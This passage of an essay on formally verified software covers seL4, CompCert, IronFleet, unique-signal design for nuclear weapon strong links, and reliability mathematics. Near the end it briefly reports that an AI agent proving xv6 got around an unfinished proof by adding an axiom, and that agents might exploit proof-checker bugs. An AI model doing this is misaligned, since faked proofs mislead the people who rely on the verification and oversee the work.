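The seL4 project also tests code that it has already proved correct, which the seL4 Foundation describes as "testing the specification". If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel matches its specification, so a failed test can show that the specification differs from what the developers intended. The foundation still warns that users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers. AI tools now write specifications too, and *Specula* (2026) reports that generated specifications helped to find 249 bugs in 48 systems, but no tool can determine what a system's users want.

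### Where verified systems have failed

The best evidence on how much these gaps matter comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, even though each system had a machine-checked proof.

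| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success when the prover had crashed |
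| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because the researchers specifically looked for them, and protocols are notoriously hard to get right. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They caution against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes and the unverified ones were mostly much larger and had many users. They offer a plausible explanation for finding none, which is that a proved component can violate a proved property only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or tools that hides it.

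Most of the bugs, 11 in all, were in ordinary code that no proof covered, comparable to seL4's boot code and assembly. Nine of them made servers crash or hang, which might be harmless in a device that only has to avoid acting, but others returned wrong data. One crash happened in code generated from a proof. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use. The function used more memory as its input grew, and it overflowed when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

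IronFleet's code filtered out duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Duplicates occur because networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a client that gets no answer may send its request again. If the request is to add 1 to a counter, carrying it out twice gives the wrong result. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

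IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove did not include filtering duplicates. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally rely on such a system to execute each request exactly once. Both sides accept the theorem, and their only disagreement is about what users are entitled to expect, which a proof cannot settle.

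The loss of the Mars Polar Lander also came from a gap between a correct program and its purpose. The engineers' reasoning amounted to this:

- the software shuts off the engines when the legs send a signal;
- the legs send a signal when the spacecraft is on the ground;
- therefore, the software shuts off the engines when the spacecraft is on the ground.

The reasoning is valid, and a proof about the software could have established the first line. But the legs also sent signals as they unfolded during the descent. A proof might still have helped indirectly. Smith observes that trying to prove a program correct forces people to write down their model of the world, and that they often notice errors in the process. Someone who had to write "only on the ground" might have checked with the engineers who designed the legs.

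Leveson gives another example, in which Navy aircraft were transporting missiles. As part of a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would choose a different missile if the selected one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

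Leveson also wrote, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This slightly overstates the case. A proof would probably have caught the Therac-25's faulty counter if a specification had required the machine to check its setup every time. But nobody had written such a specification, so even there the programmers first needed someone to state what the machine must never do.

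### Twenty-four events from five keystrokes

Nuclear safety has its own example of how software could do exactly what its designers wanted and still destroy a safety mechanism. The unique signal for a modern strong link consists of 24 events, each of type A or type B. The events must arrive one at a time, for reasons Cooper (2002) explains in the Sandia report *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*.

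Think of an accident as spinning a roulette wheel that nobody has inspected. If the wheel has four sectors and one of them is dangerous, nobody can say how likely a single spin is to land on it, because that sector might cover almost the whole wheel. Now suppose instead that the wheel has two sectors, A and B, and that the only dangerous result is an A followed by a B. If the probability of A is p, the probability of danger is

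p(1 − p) ≤ ¼.

This holds for every p, because a wheel that favours A makes B less likely. For 24 spins and a pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs, the limit is

p¹²(1 − p)¹² ≤ (½)²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The designer doesn't need to know how the wheel is weighted, just as the designer of a weak link doesn't need to know how the aircraft crashed.

But this calculation assumes that the spins are independent, and Cooper warns against using (½)ⁿ to estimate the real probability for n events. An accident could produce dependent events. For example, a damaged circuit might oscillate, and Cooper shows that adding three simple oscillations can reproduce a real pattern. If each event may depend on the one before it, the worst-case probability for a modern pattern is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A rough allowance for other kinds of dependence raises this to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 400 times (½)²⁴. Cooper uses such figures to compare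 designs and does not trust them as failure rates. Energy might also bypass the strong link electrically or mechanically, without any signal.

Sending the events separately makes dependence less likely. Stan Spray, a colleague of Cooper's, compared the signal to the word "Albuquerque", which might come up in any telephone conversation. One crossed line is enough to set off a receiver that acts on the whole word, but the line must cross eleven times to set off a receiver that needs each letter in a separate call.

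Several designers outside Sandia overlooked this. One of them proposed a keypad that turned eight keystrokes into 47 events for an older strong link. The supporting analysis treated each keystroke as an independent choice among 16 keys, which gave a probability of accidental entry of

(1/16)⁸ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Cooper instead considered only the seven keys that the sequence used, and assumed that some keys were likely to follow others because of their positions on the keypad. The result was

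1/7 × (½)⁴ × (¾)³ ≈ 0.004.

Cooper doesn't claim that this answer is right either, but slightly different assumptions raised the estimate more than ten-million-fold, above the one in a thousand that designers require of each subsystem.

Another design used software to turn five keystrokes into 48 events, enough for both of a weapon's strong links. The program was so complicated that its designers did not realise what it did. Cooper worked through it and found that the output depended only on whether each key was odd or even. Five random digits would therefore have a (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of producing both signals. The two strong links were also supposed to be independent, but both relied on the same five keystrokes.

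A proof might have exposed the odd-and-even problem, depending on the specification. Suppose that the specification had been strict:

if the keystrokes are the authorised ones, send the signal; otherwise, send nothing.

A programmer could prove that a program meets this specification, and the program would still be dangerous. An accident would no longer have to imitate 24 separate events. It could send the signal by imitating five keystrokes or by making the processor jump to the code that sends it. The strong link would work as designed, but the argument for its safety would no longer apply.

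A better specification would restrict what each event may depend on. Let x₁ to x₂₄ be the events that enter the program and y₁ to y₂₄ the events that leave it. The program should send one message for each event it receives, and

yᵢ = xᵢ for every i.

A program that starts from five keystrokes can't meet this requirement, because it doesn't have 24 inputs. Proving that a program meets it should be easy if the program only passes events along. But a programmer would have to know to ask for this requirement, and that knowledge comes from thinking about accidents. Sandia's managers made it a policy in 1989 by requiring one event per message, partly to avoid having to analyse how a whole communication system would behave in an accident.

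More software checks are not a substitute. Another proposal required 429 software tests to succeed before any part of the signal could get through. Its designers put the probability of random data passing all of them at about 7 × 10⁻¹³⁰. But every test ended by checking the same processor bit, so if that bit stuck at zero, all 429 would succeed.

### The argument over program proof

People were arguing about whether proofs could justify trust in software long before seL4. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) claimed that proofs could not. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to one another, generalise it and use it. Nobody, they thought, would do this with the proof of a program, which is very long and dull. They also thought real programs change too often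 for proofs to keep up. They imagined a programmer repeatedly submitting a real program to an automatic checker, and predicted that "the message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

seL4 and CompCert have refuted the prediction, and AI agents have kept the xv6 proof up to date as the kernel changed. The argument about reading has also lost most of its force, since a proof assistant checks every step and doesn't get bored. But people still have to read the theorem and the specification, or they may miss a false assumption like the one about xv6's disk. A specification that many people use, test and criticise is therefore more trustworthy than one that only its author has studied, much as De Millo and colleagues said of mathematical proofs.

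Their other objections have held up better. Requirements start out as informal ideas and programs are formal, so someone has to get from one to the other informally. They add that a proof has value only if the program and the specification come from independent sources. If developers keep adjusting both until they agree, both can end up containing the same misunderstanding. Having different people write some of the checks, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend, restores part of this independence.

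Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war. It begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States because its radar had detected the rising moon. Officers doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

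Smith sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. The designers' model of the world did not include radar echoes from the moon. They would have based the specification on the same model, so the program could have met it perfectly. A proof compares a program with its specification, but there is no mathematical theory for checking the model against the world. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same weakness, because they also rely on a model. Only experience in the real setting can reveal what the model lacks, and nobody can get that experience for a system meant to fight a nuclear war.

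The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that proof could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. In Fetzer's view, a program is instead a causal model of an algorithm, because running it makes a physical machine do things. The computer scientist John McCarthy responded to the controversy with a set of questions and answers, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), which notes that Alan Turing and John von Neumann showed how to prove small programs correct in the 1940s.

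Fetzer is right that logic alone cannot guarantee what a machine will do, as Rowhammer demonstrates, but the same is true of every engineering calculation. Civil engineers work out whether a bridge will stand using mathematics that describes an ideal bridge. Murray and van Oorschot accept the distinction between claims about models and claims about the world, and note that nobody calls a bridge "formally verified". They still find proofs valuable, partly because a proof narrows what an evaluator has to examine, as seL4's developers also argue. Fetzer's argument therefore counts against anyone who promises certainty, but it applies equally when the link between the model and the machine is strong.

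Smith's objection is more serious for a safety engineer. The moon and the lander's legs were ordinary parts of the environment that careful teams had overlooked or misunderstood, and more careful proofs would not have revealed these mistakes. How much this matters depends on how much of the world a specification has to describe.

### Does a mechanical switch have the same problem?

Mechanical devices can also meet the wrong requirement. The designers of the old ready/safe switches took 28 volts to mean that the crew wanted to arm the weapon, but a loose wire could supply the same voltage. This is the same mistake as the one about the lander's legs.

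Smith makes a similar point about refrigerators. A buyer might specify the temperature, volume, price and power consumption, but forget to say that the refrigerator must not throw objects when someone opens the door. The specification can also be too strict. If it requires the temperature always to stay between 3 and 6 degrees, the refrigerator will fail when its owner puts a running toaster inside.

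The unique signal can't be fully specified either. There are about 17 million possible patterns of 24 events, but only a few dozen pass Sandia's first screening tests. Cooper gives an example of a pattern that looks as random as the real ones by several statistical measures, but is unsuitable because it differs in only one position from the output of a very simple circuit, which an accident might create. Experienced staff may reject a pattern because something about it bothers them. The one-in-a-million limit applies only to "credible" accidents, a word that Cooper says nobody can define precisely.

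Still, "block this energy unless the signal arrives" is much easier to judge than a kernel's specification, mainly because of how it treats cases that its author forgot. Length matters less, since Smith's factoring specification was just as short and was wrong twice. That specification permits any answer it doesn't rule out, so forgetting about 1 × 14 allowed a bad answer. The strong link's requirement forbids everything except one event, so the switch must stay safe even in a lightning strike or short circuit that its designers never considered. The early-warning system lacked this protection and treated an echo that its designers had not expected as an attack.

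The requirement is also physical. An engineer can measure whether energy gets through a switch, and if none does, the weapon cannot detonate as designed. A kernel's specification describes threads, messages and capabilities, and meeting it does not by itself make anything safe. Whether a system built on seL4 is safe depends on what its other programs do and which capabilities they hold.

seL4's integrity theorem also forbids everything except what the policy permits. But a strong link has one exception, while a policy can have hundreds, and an engineer has to judge whether each of them is safe. Small weapon controllers are more promising in this respect. Armstrong's group at Sandia could state a requirement such as "never close this switch without the signal" directly about a controller, and prove it without describing everything else the controller does. For a learned model that has to recognise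 a pedestrian, nobody knows how to write down the full requirement at all.

A short requirement can also contain an exception that is difficult to assess. "Unless the signal arrives" is safe only because Sandia spent decades working out which signals an accident is unlikely to imitate and how to send them. If the exception were "unless the computer authorises it", the requirement would be just as short, but an engineer could not assess it without knowing everything that might lead the computer to authorise the action.

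## What failure rate can a proof and its track record support?

The Walske limits are numerical, so an engineer who wants to rely on a proved program must estimate the probability that the hardware model left something out or that the specification was wrong. No theorem gives that probability, but seL4 has been in use for more than a decade, so one can at least ask how often it has failed.

### The record so far

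According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, or an integrity violation since the integrity proof. The kernel now runs in mass-produced electric cars, an air-to-ground communication system, and autonomous aircraft.

Heiser quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, or 10 to 30 in a kernel of seL4's size. seL4's own history is a better comparison. Before the group finished the proof, it and others had found 160 defects in about 8,700 lines of C, or 18 per thousand. The foundation is counting defects in its own product, but it released the code and proofs in 2014, and anyone who found a counterexample would have had good reason to publish it.

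Unverified code has a worse record. The foundation has found small defects in every class of it, even within the verified configurations. The table lists five security defects from its release notes, *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Release with the fix | Affected systems | Effect | Affects verified configurations? |
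|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Arm, virtual machines on several cores | kernel crash | no |
| 14.0.0 | x86 with virtual machines | kernel crash | no |
| 16.0.0 | x86 with virtual machines | attacker's code runs with the kernel's privileges | no |
| 16.0.0 | Arm with virtual machines | one thread can overwrite another's value in a register | yes |
| 16.0.0 | 32-bit Arm without virtual machines | kernel crash | yes |

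The last defect was in every earlier version of seL4, including the only configuration that has all the proofs. A program could place a page of memory in its address space and then remove the page table that made the page reachable. The program still held a capability for the page, and if it then called the kernel to clear the page from the cache, the whole system crashed because the kernel did not check whether the page was still reachable. The proof did not rule this out because it assumes that cache operations work. Systems built with seL4's two standard frameworks were safe because they don't give components the capabilities needed for the attack.

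The proved code has had no known defects in 17 years, but the kernel that contains it has had at least one critical defect for as long as it has existed. A failure rate has to describe the whole kernel, because a crash does the same harm whether or not the proof covered the faulty line.

### Deliberate searches for bugs

Years of use are weak evidence if nobody has tried hard to break the program. People have tried hard to break CompCert, the verified compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. If one compiler's version gives a different answer, that compiler probably has a bug.

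"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. At first this included CompCert, which had six such silent errors in the part that translates C into the compiler's internal language, which nobody had proved correct. One error made CompCert treat the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x) as false, although the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1. Another problem came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit on a 16-bit field, but the assembler caught the oversized values.

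CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the compiler. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find any wrong translations in the development version, despite about six years of processor time spent searching, and CompCert was the only compiler tested for which this was true.

AI has since made such searches much cheaper. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the test would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran about 106 million test inputs, most of them generated by tools that mutate files in search of crashes. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere:

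- The library's archive reader, which nobody had verified, trusted a file size written in the archive. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, added 24 to a requested size without checking for overflow. A request for almost 2⁶⁴ bytes therefore produced a buffer of about 23 bytes, and the program could write past its end.

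The results for seL4 are similar, though less detailed. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues behind release 17.0.0. The release included an audit of the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The foundation has not announced any defect in the proved code as a result.

The same kind of search has found many flaws in Linux, an unproved kernel. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated system had found and confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. But Linux has tens of millions of lines, so the run found fewer than one such flaw per 10,000 lines, and it might have found none in an unproved kernel as small as seL4 just by chance. The 144 defects found by proving seL4 are therefore better evidence that proof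 removes bugs.

### How much can testing show?

A demand is an occasion on which a device must respond correctly. A faulty program fails on every input in some fixed set, and its probability of failure is the chance that the next demand supplies an input from that set. Leveson objected that engineers cannot give software a failure probability because it does not fail at random, but this definition requires only that the demands be random.

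Let p be this probability. If demands are independent, the chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a program is better than p, an engineer needs a run so long that a program with failure probability p would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small,

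n ≥ 3/p, approximately.

Running n demands without a failure supports a claimed failure rate of about 3/n per demand. A rate of one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 demands, one in a million takes three million, and one in a billion takes three billion. If one demand fails, supporting a failure rate of p takes about 4.7/p demands instead of 3/p.

At one test per second, three million tests take five weeks and three billion take 95 years. Five weeks is not long, and testing a program does not destroy it. But the formula holds only if the tests occur with the same probabilities as real demands and the testers can always recognise a wrong response. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in ten thousand.

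The test of lean-zip did not meet these conditions, so dividing 3 by 106 million does not give a failure rate, even though the result, about 3 in 100 million, is far better than one in a million. The tools selected inputs to cause crashes, not to resemble the files that people compress, and they could not detect a wrong answer that did no damage to memory. Similarly, version 2.8 of LLVM, a mainstream compiler, mistranslated only about 2 of the million random programs that Yang and colleagues gave it, but someone whose own program triggered the bug would have got the wrong translation every time.

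For aircraft, regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Rushby explain where this figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and none of them should happen in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of about

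1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Showing this by experience would take three billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 years of flying for that fleet. Two 1993 papers, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued more generally that testing cannot establish rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

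The one-in-a-million limit for accidents is even harder to test, because each demand is an accident, and nobody knows how likely each kind of accident is. Weaver reports that when Sandia formed a safety department in the late 1960s, its engineers concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, so they could infer little about future accidents from past survival.

### Treating perfection as a probability

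The evidence for seL4 includes a proof as well as a long record of use. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a way to count the proof as evidence. They call a component "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is in use. This condition is stronger than having a valid proof in one way, because a program that meets a wrong specification is not perfect, and weaker in another, because only critical failures count. For example, if a controller's switch stays open when the software crashes, a bug that can only crash the software does not make it imperfect. They leave out random hardware failures, which they consider small and better understood.

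Let q be the probability that a program is imperfect. A proof should make q small, and failure-free use then adds to the assurance. Suppose the program has handled n demands without failing. If it is imperfect, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability p. To fail for the first time on the next demand, it must be imperfect, survive n demands and then fail, which has probability

q × (1 − p)ⁿ × p.

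If p is large, the program would probably have failed already. If p is tiny, it probably won't fail next time either. The worst value is about 1/n, which makes the expression about q/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Dividing by the probability of having got this far, which is at least 1 − q, gives

P(next demand fails) ≤ q / ((1 − q) × e × n), approximately.

With q = 0.01 and n = 3,700, the limit is one in a million. An engineer who is 99% sure that the program is perfect therefore needs a few thousand representative demands instead of three million. The comparison is slightly inexact because the three million demands give 95% confidence in a failure rate, while the few thousand limit the probability that a single demand fails, given the engineer's beliefs.

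The calculation is less helpful for a long service life. Each further demand gives an undiscovered fault another chance to cause a failure, so the risk over the whole life could approach q. To meet a limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime, q would have to be extremely small, or something else would have to reduce the risk.

### Splitting the claim in two

Sandia's engineers faced the same difficulty with mechanical devices. Cooper writes that they judged one in a million unattainable with a single safety device. They decided on two subsystems, each with its own strong link, and aimed to make each one significantly better than one in a thousand per accident. If both must fail before the weapon can detonate, and the failures are independent, then

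10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Weaver adds that three such subsystems together can reach a failure rate of one in a billion. Cooper warns in a footnote that multiplying the rates is defensible only if the subsystems are independent.

Software engineers have tried the same thing by having separate teams write programs for the same task. The trouble is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, that each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails once in a thousand demands. But even if they fail independently on the hard demands, both fail together with probability

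0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴,

which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Experiments, including one that Leveson ran with John Knight, have confirmed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The effect isn't universal. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, perhaps because compilers differ so much internally. But an engineer cannot assume that a new pair of programs will behave like the compilers.

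Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the second program. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that the system fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software.

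Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The reactor is in danger only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, and does not depend on which demand arrives. If the assessor already knows how often A fails, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail this time. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

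P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect).

If both are one in a thousand, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Hard demands do not invalidate this bound, because the formula does not use B's failure rate. In a weapon, A and B would be two barriers, each able to block arming energy on its own.

The product requires that either system can keep the plant or weapon safe without the other, and that they share almost nothing. If both read the same faulty sensor, or their designers both misunderstood the same requirement, they can fail together. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but not in the tanks that fed those engines. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used commands from whichever one was rated healthier.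 A fault in that computer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate system detected the low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning because the two main computers had not both failed.

To allow for shared causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability that something defeats both systems at once:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for such causes, however good the design looks. With two factors of one in a thousand, the limit becomes

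10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 90,000. Almost all of this comes from C, so a better proof would hardly change it. Littlewood and Rushby think that an assessor could plausibly put shared causes as low as 10⁻⁷ for a system with little in common between its parts. Even then the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the limit for a weapon in an accident.

The assessor's beliefs can also be linked. If A fails during tests, the assessor may suspect that its designers misread the requirements, and then trust B less too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that beliefs about the two probabilities will not be independent. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo proposed a rule that does not require independence, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that A fails less than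 once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, though there is a remaining 15% doubt in which the failure rate could be much higher.

### Where would the probability of imperfection come from?

Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that developers might have written for the same task with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the fraction of these programs that contain a critical fault. This fraction can't be measured directly because the programs are hypothetical, so the closest evidence comes from real programs with proofs.

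That evidence looks very different depending on which faults one counts. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar had 16 bugs among them, CompCert had its errors in translating C, lean-zip had a faulty archive reader, and seL4 had the cache defect. All six were imperfect if any fault in the system counts, but none is known to have been if the only faults that count are places where proved code violates its theorem.

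Littlewood and Rushby's definition falls between these. It covers the unproved parts of a system but counts only faults that could cause a critical failure. Many of the bugs above only crashed something, and a small weapon controller has no archive reader and perhaps no cache. The controller's probability of imperfection could therefore be much lower than this history suggests, but there are few comparable programs to estimate it from. By the 3/n rule, supporting a figure of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 similar programs, all of them perfect. Even then, nobody could confirm that they were perfect, only that they had not failed so far. The cache defect would not have kept any version of seL4 before July 2026 from passing that test.

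The estimate must also include the chance that the proof tool is wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it display an absurdly short proof of that theorem as checked. seL4's proofs use Isabelle/HOL, so this bug does not affect them. A person writing an honest proof would be unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI agent that tries thousands of variations until the tool accepts one might be more likely to. One of the agents that worked on xv6 similarly got around a proof it could not finish by adding an axiom. Checking the finished proof with a second, separately written program would reduce the risk.

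Littlewood and Rushby report that estimates between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand are credible. They use one in a hundred in their example because, they say, nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. Combined with 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻⁵ for shared causes, that figure gives a system failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The best evidence offered for lower failure rates comes from aviation. Developers of the most critical aircraft software follow a strict process, and regulators accept the software in roles where failures must occur less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby argue that its good record is better explained by most of it having no critical faults than by all of it having faults that almost never appear. Littlewood and Povyakalo support this argument mathematically, showing that a growing record without failures should increase confidence that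 the software has no such faults.

This is reasonable, but it relies on a long history of similar programs built in similar ways, which proved controllers do not yet have. AI-written proofs may supply many more examples, but they would come from a new process whose typical mistakes people are still learning.

Littlewood and Rushby say that if final testing reveals even one critical failure, a claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers must replace the whole component. When the foundation announced the cache defect in seL4 on 32-bit Arm, an assessor who had claimed perfection for that kernel would have had to withdraw the claim if a crash was critical in their system and programs could get the capabilities needed to trigger the defect. By contrast, a component with a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand can fail occasionally without refuting the claim.

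### Two kinds of independence

Both arguments multiply two figures of about one in a thousand to get one in a million, but their reasons for multiplying differ. Sandia multiplies the failure probabilities of two devices in the same accident. A severe fire makes both devices more likely to fail, just as a difficult input makes two programs more likely to fail.

If only 1 accident in 100 is severe, and the devices fail only in those, each must fail in no more than 1 severe accident in 100 to keep the joint probability at one in a million:

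0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

Each device would then fail in 1 of 10,000 accidents overall, a tenth of the rate that the simple multiplication allows. This is one reason to aim well below one in a thousand.

Sandia's engineers also work to make the failures independent. Each strong link responds to its own signal, with a pattern unrelated to the other's. By the early 1980s, the goal was for people to start each signal with a separate action, so that one mistake could not send both. The weak links protect against the most obvious shared cause of failure, a long fire. These are good physical reasons to expect independence, and engineers can test parts of them, but they do not prove it. Weaver notes that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs become more complex.

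Littlewood and Rushby's argument has the advantage that it does not depend on knowing what makes a demand hard, because independence follows mostly from the definition of perfection. But the assessor must supply the probability of imperfection and the allowance for shared causes, and there is less direct evidence for either than for how a switch behaves in a fire.

Still, the strong link's failure rate of one in a thousand also rests on argument. Showing it with 95% confidence would take 3,000 tests without a failure for each relevant kind of accident. An assessor who accepts this mechanical figure cannot reject a figure for software merely because it rests on judgment.

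An engineer could also combine the two approaches, using a strong link as A and a proved controller as B. The product might then apply in normal conditions, as long as the controller does not produce the strong link's signal and the two share nothing else. It would not apply in a crash or a fire, because Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures on the grounds that they are comparatively rare and well understood. Hardware failures in a burning circuit board are neither, and they can make a controller with perfect code send the wrong voltage.

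## How large a program can be proved correct?

A weapon controller about as simple as a dishwasher's needs only a small proof, but most of the software people depend on is far larger. Until recently, programs with proofs as thorough as seL4's had thousands of lines of code rather than millions, mainly because the proofs were so expensive.

### What the seL4 proof cost

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, according to Klein and colleagues, and proving it correct took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into tools, libraries and a formal description of C, which later projects could reuse, and 11 went into seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C.

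The group expected that proving another kernel correct by the same methods would take about six person-years, and argued that this compares well with what industry already pays for certification. By a rule of thumb, certifying software at level 6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, costs $10,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and provide much less assurance than a proof.

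A proof also makes a program harder to change, and how much harder depends on what the change touches. For local optimisations, the effort of reproving was roughly proportional to the size of the change. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took another 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove, about 32% of all the verification effort up to then. Single-use reply capabilities were a much smaller change but still took about one person-year. But nobody has to fix implementation bugs in code that already has a proof.

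Small edits to a program could break proofs found by Z3, a widely used automatic solver, according to the Lean proof assistant project's slides on its history (Lean, 2026). Such proofs were too brittle for whole programs.

### Why proofs grow faster than programs

Klein and colleagues had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves every invariant. Suppose each operation adds two invariants. A kernel with 10 operations then has 20 invariants and needs 10 × 20 = 200 small proofs. One with 20 operations has 40 invariants and needs 800, so doubling the size of the program quadruples the work.

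Matichuk and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in finished proofs, whose length grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement they proved. If the same holds for a whole program with a specification of length S, the length of its proof is

P = kS²

for some constant k. A program ten times as large as seL4, with a specification ten times as long, would need a hundred times as much proof. That is 20 million lines and, at the pace of the original project, 1,100 person-years.

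This extrapolates from single statements to whole programs, and seL4's history suggests that it can overestimate the proof effort. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces made the kernel's Haskell prototype 37% larger. The proof effort should have grown by 1.37² − 1 = 88% according to the formula, but it grew by only 32%. The new features needed many new invariants but left the old ones mostly intact.

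Dividing a program into modules changes the arithmetic. If m modules of equal size each have their own specification, the total length of their proofs is

m × k(S/m)² = kS²/m.

A program ten times as large as seL4 needs 2 million lines of proof if it is divided into ten modules, instead of 20 million. If developers add more modules of the same size, the proof grows only in proportion to the program. They also have to prove that the modules work together, which takes little work if each module has a short specification and the other modules rely only on that specification.

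Compilers are well suited to being proved correct one part at a time. CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, and because refinement is transitive, its developers could prove each pass separately. Kernels are harder to divide this way because their parts keep referring to one another's data. A large program that divides easily can therefore take less effort per line to prove correct than a small kernel.

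### AI starts to write the proofs

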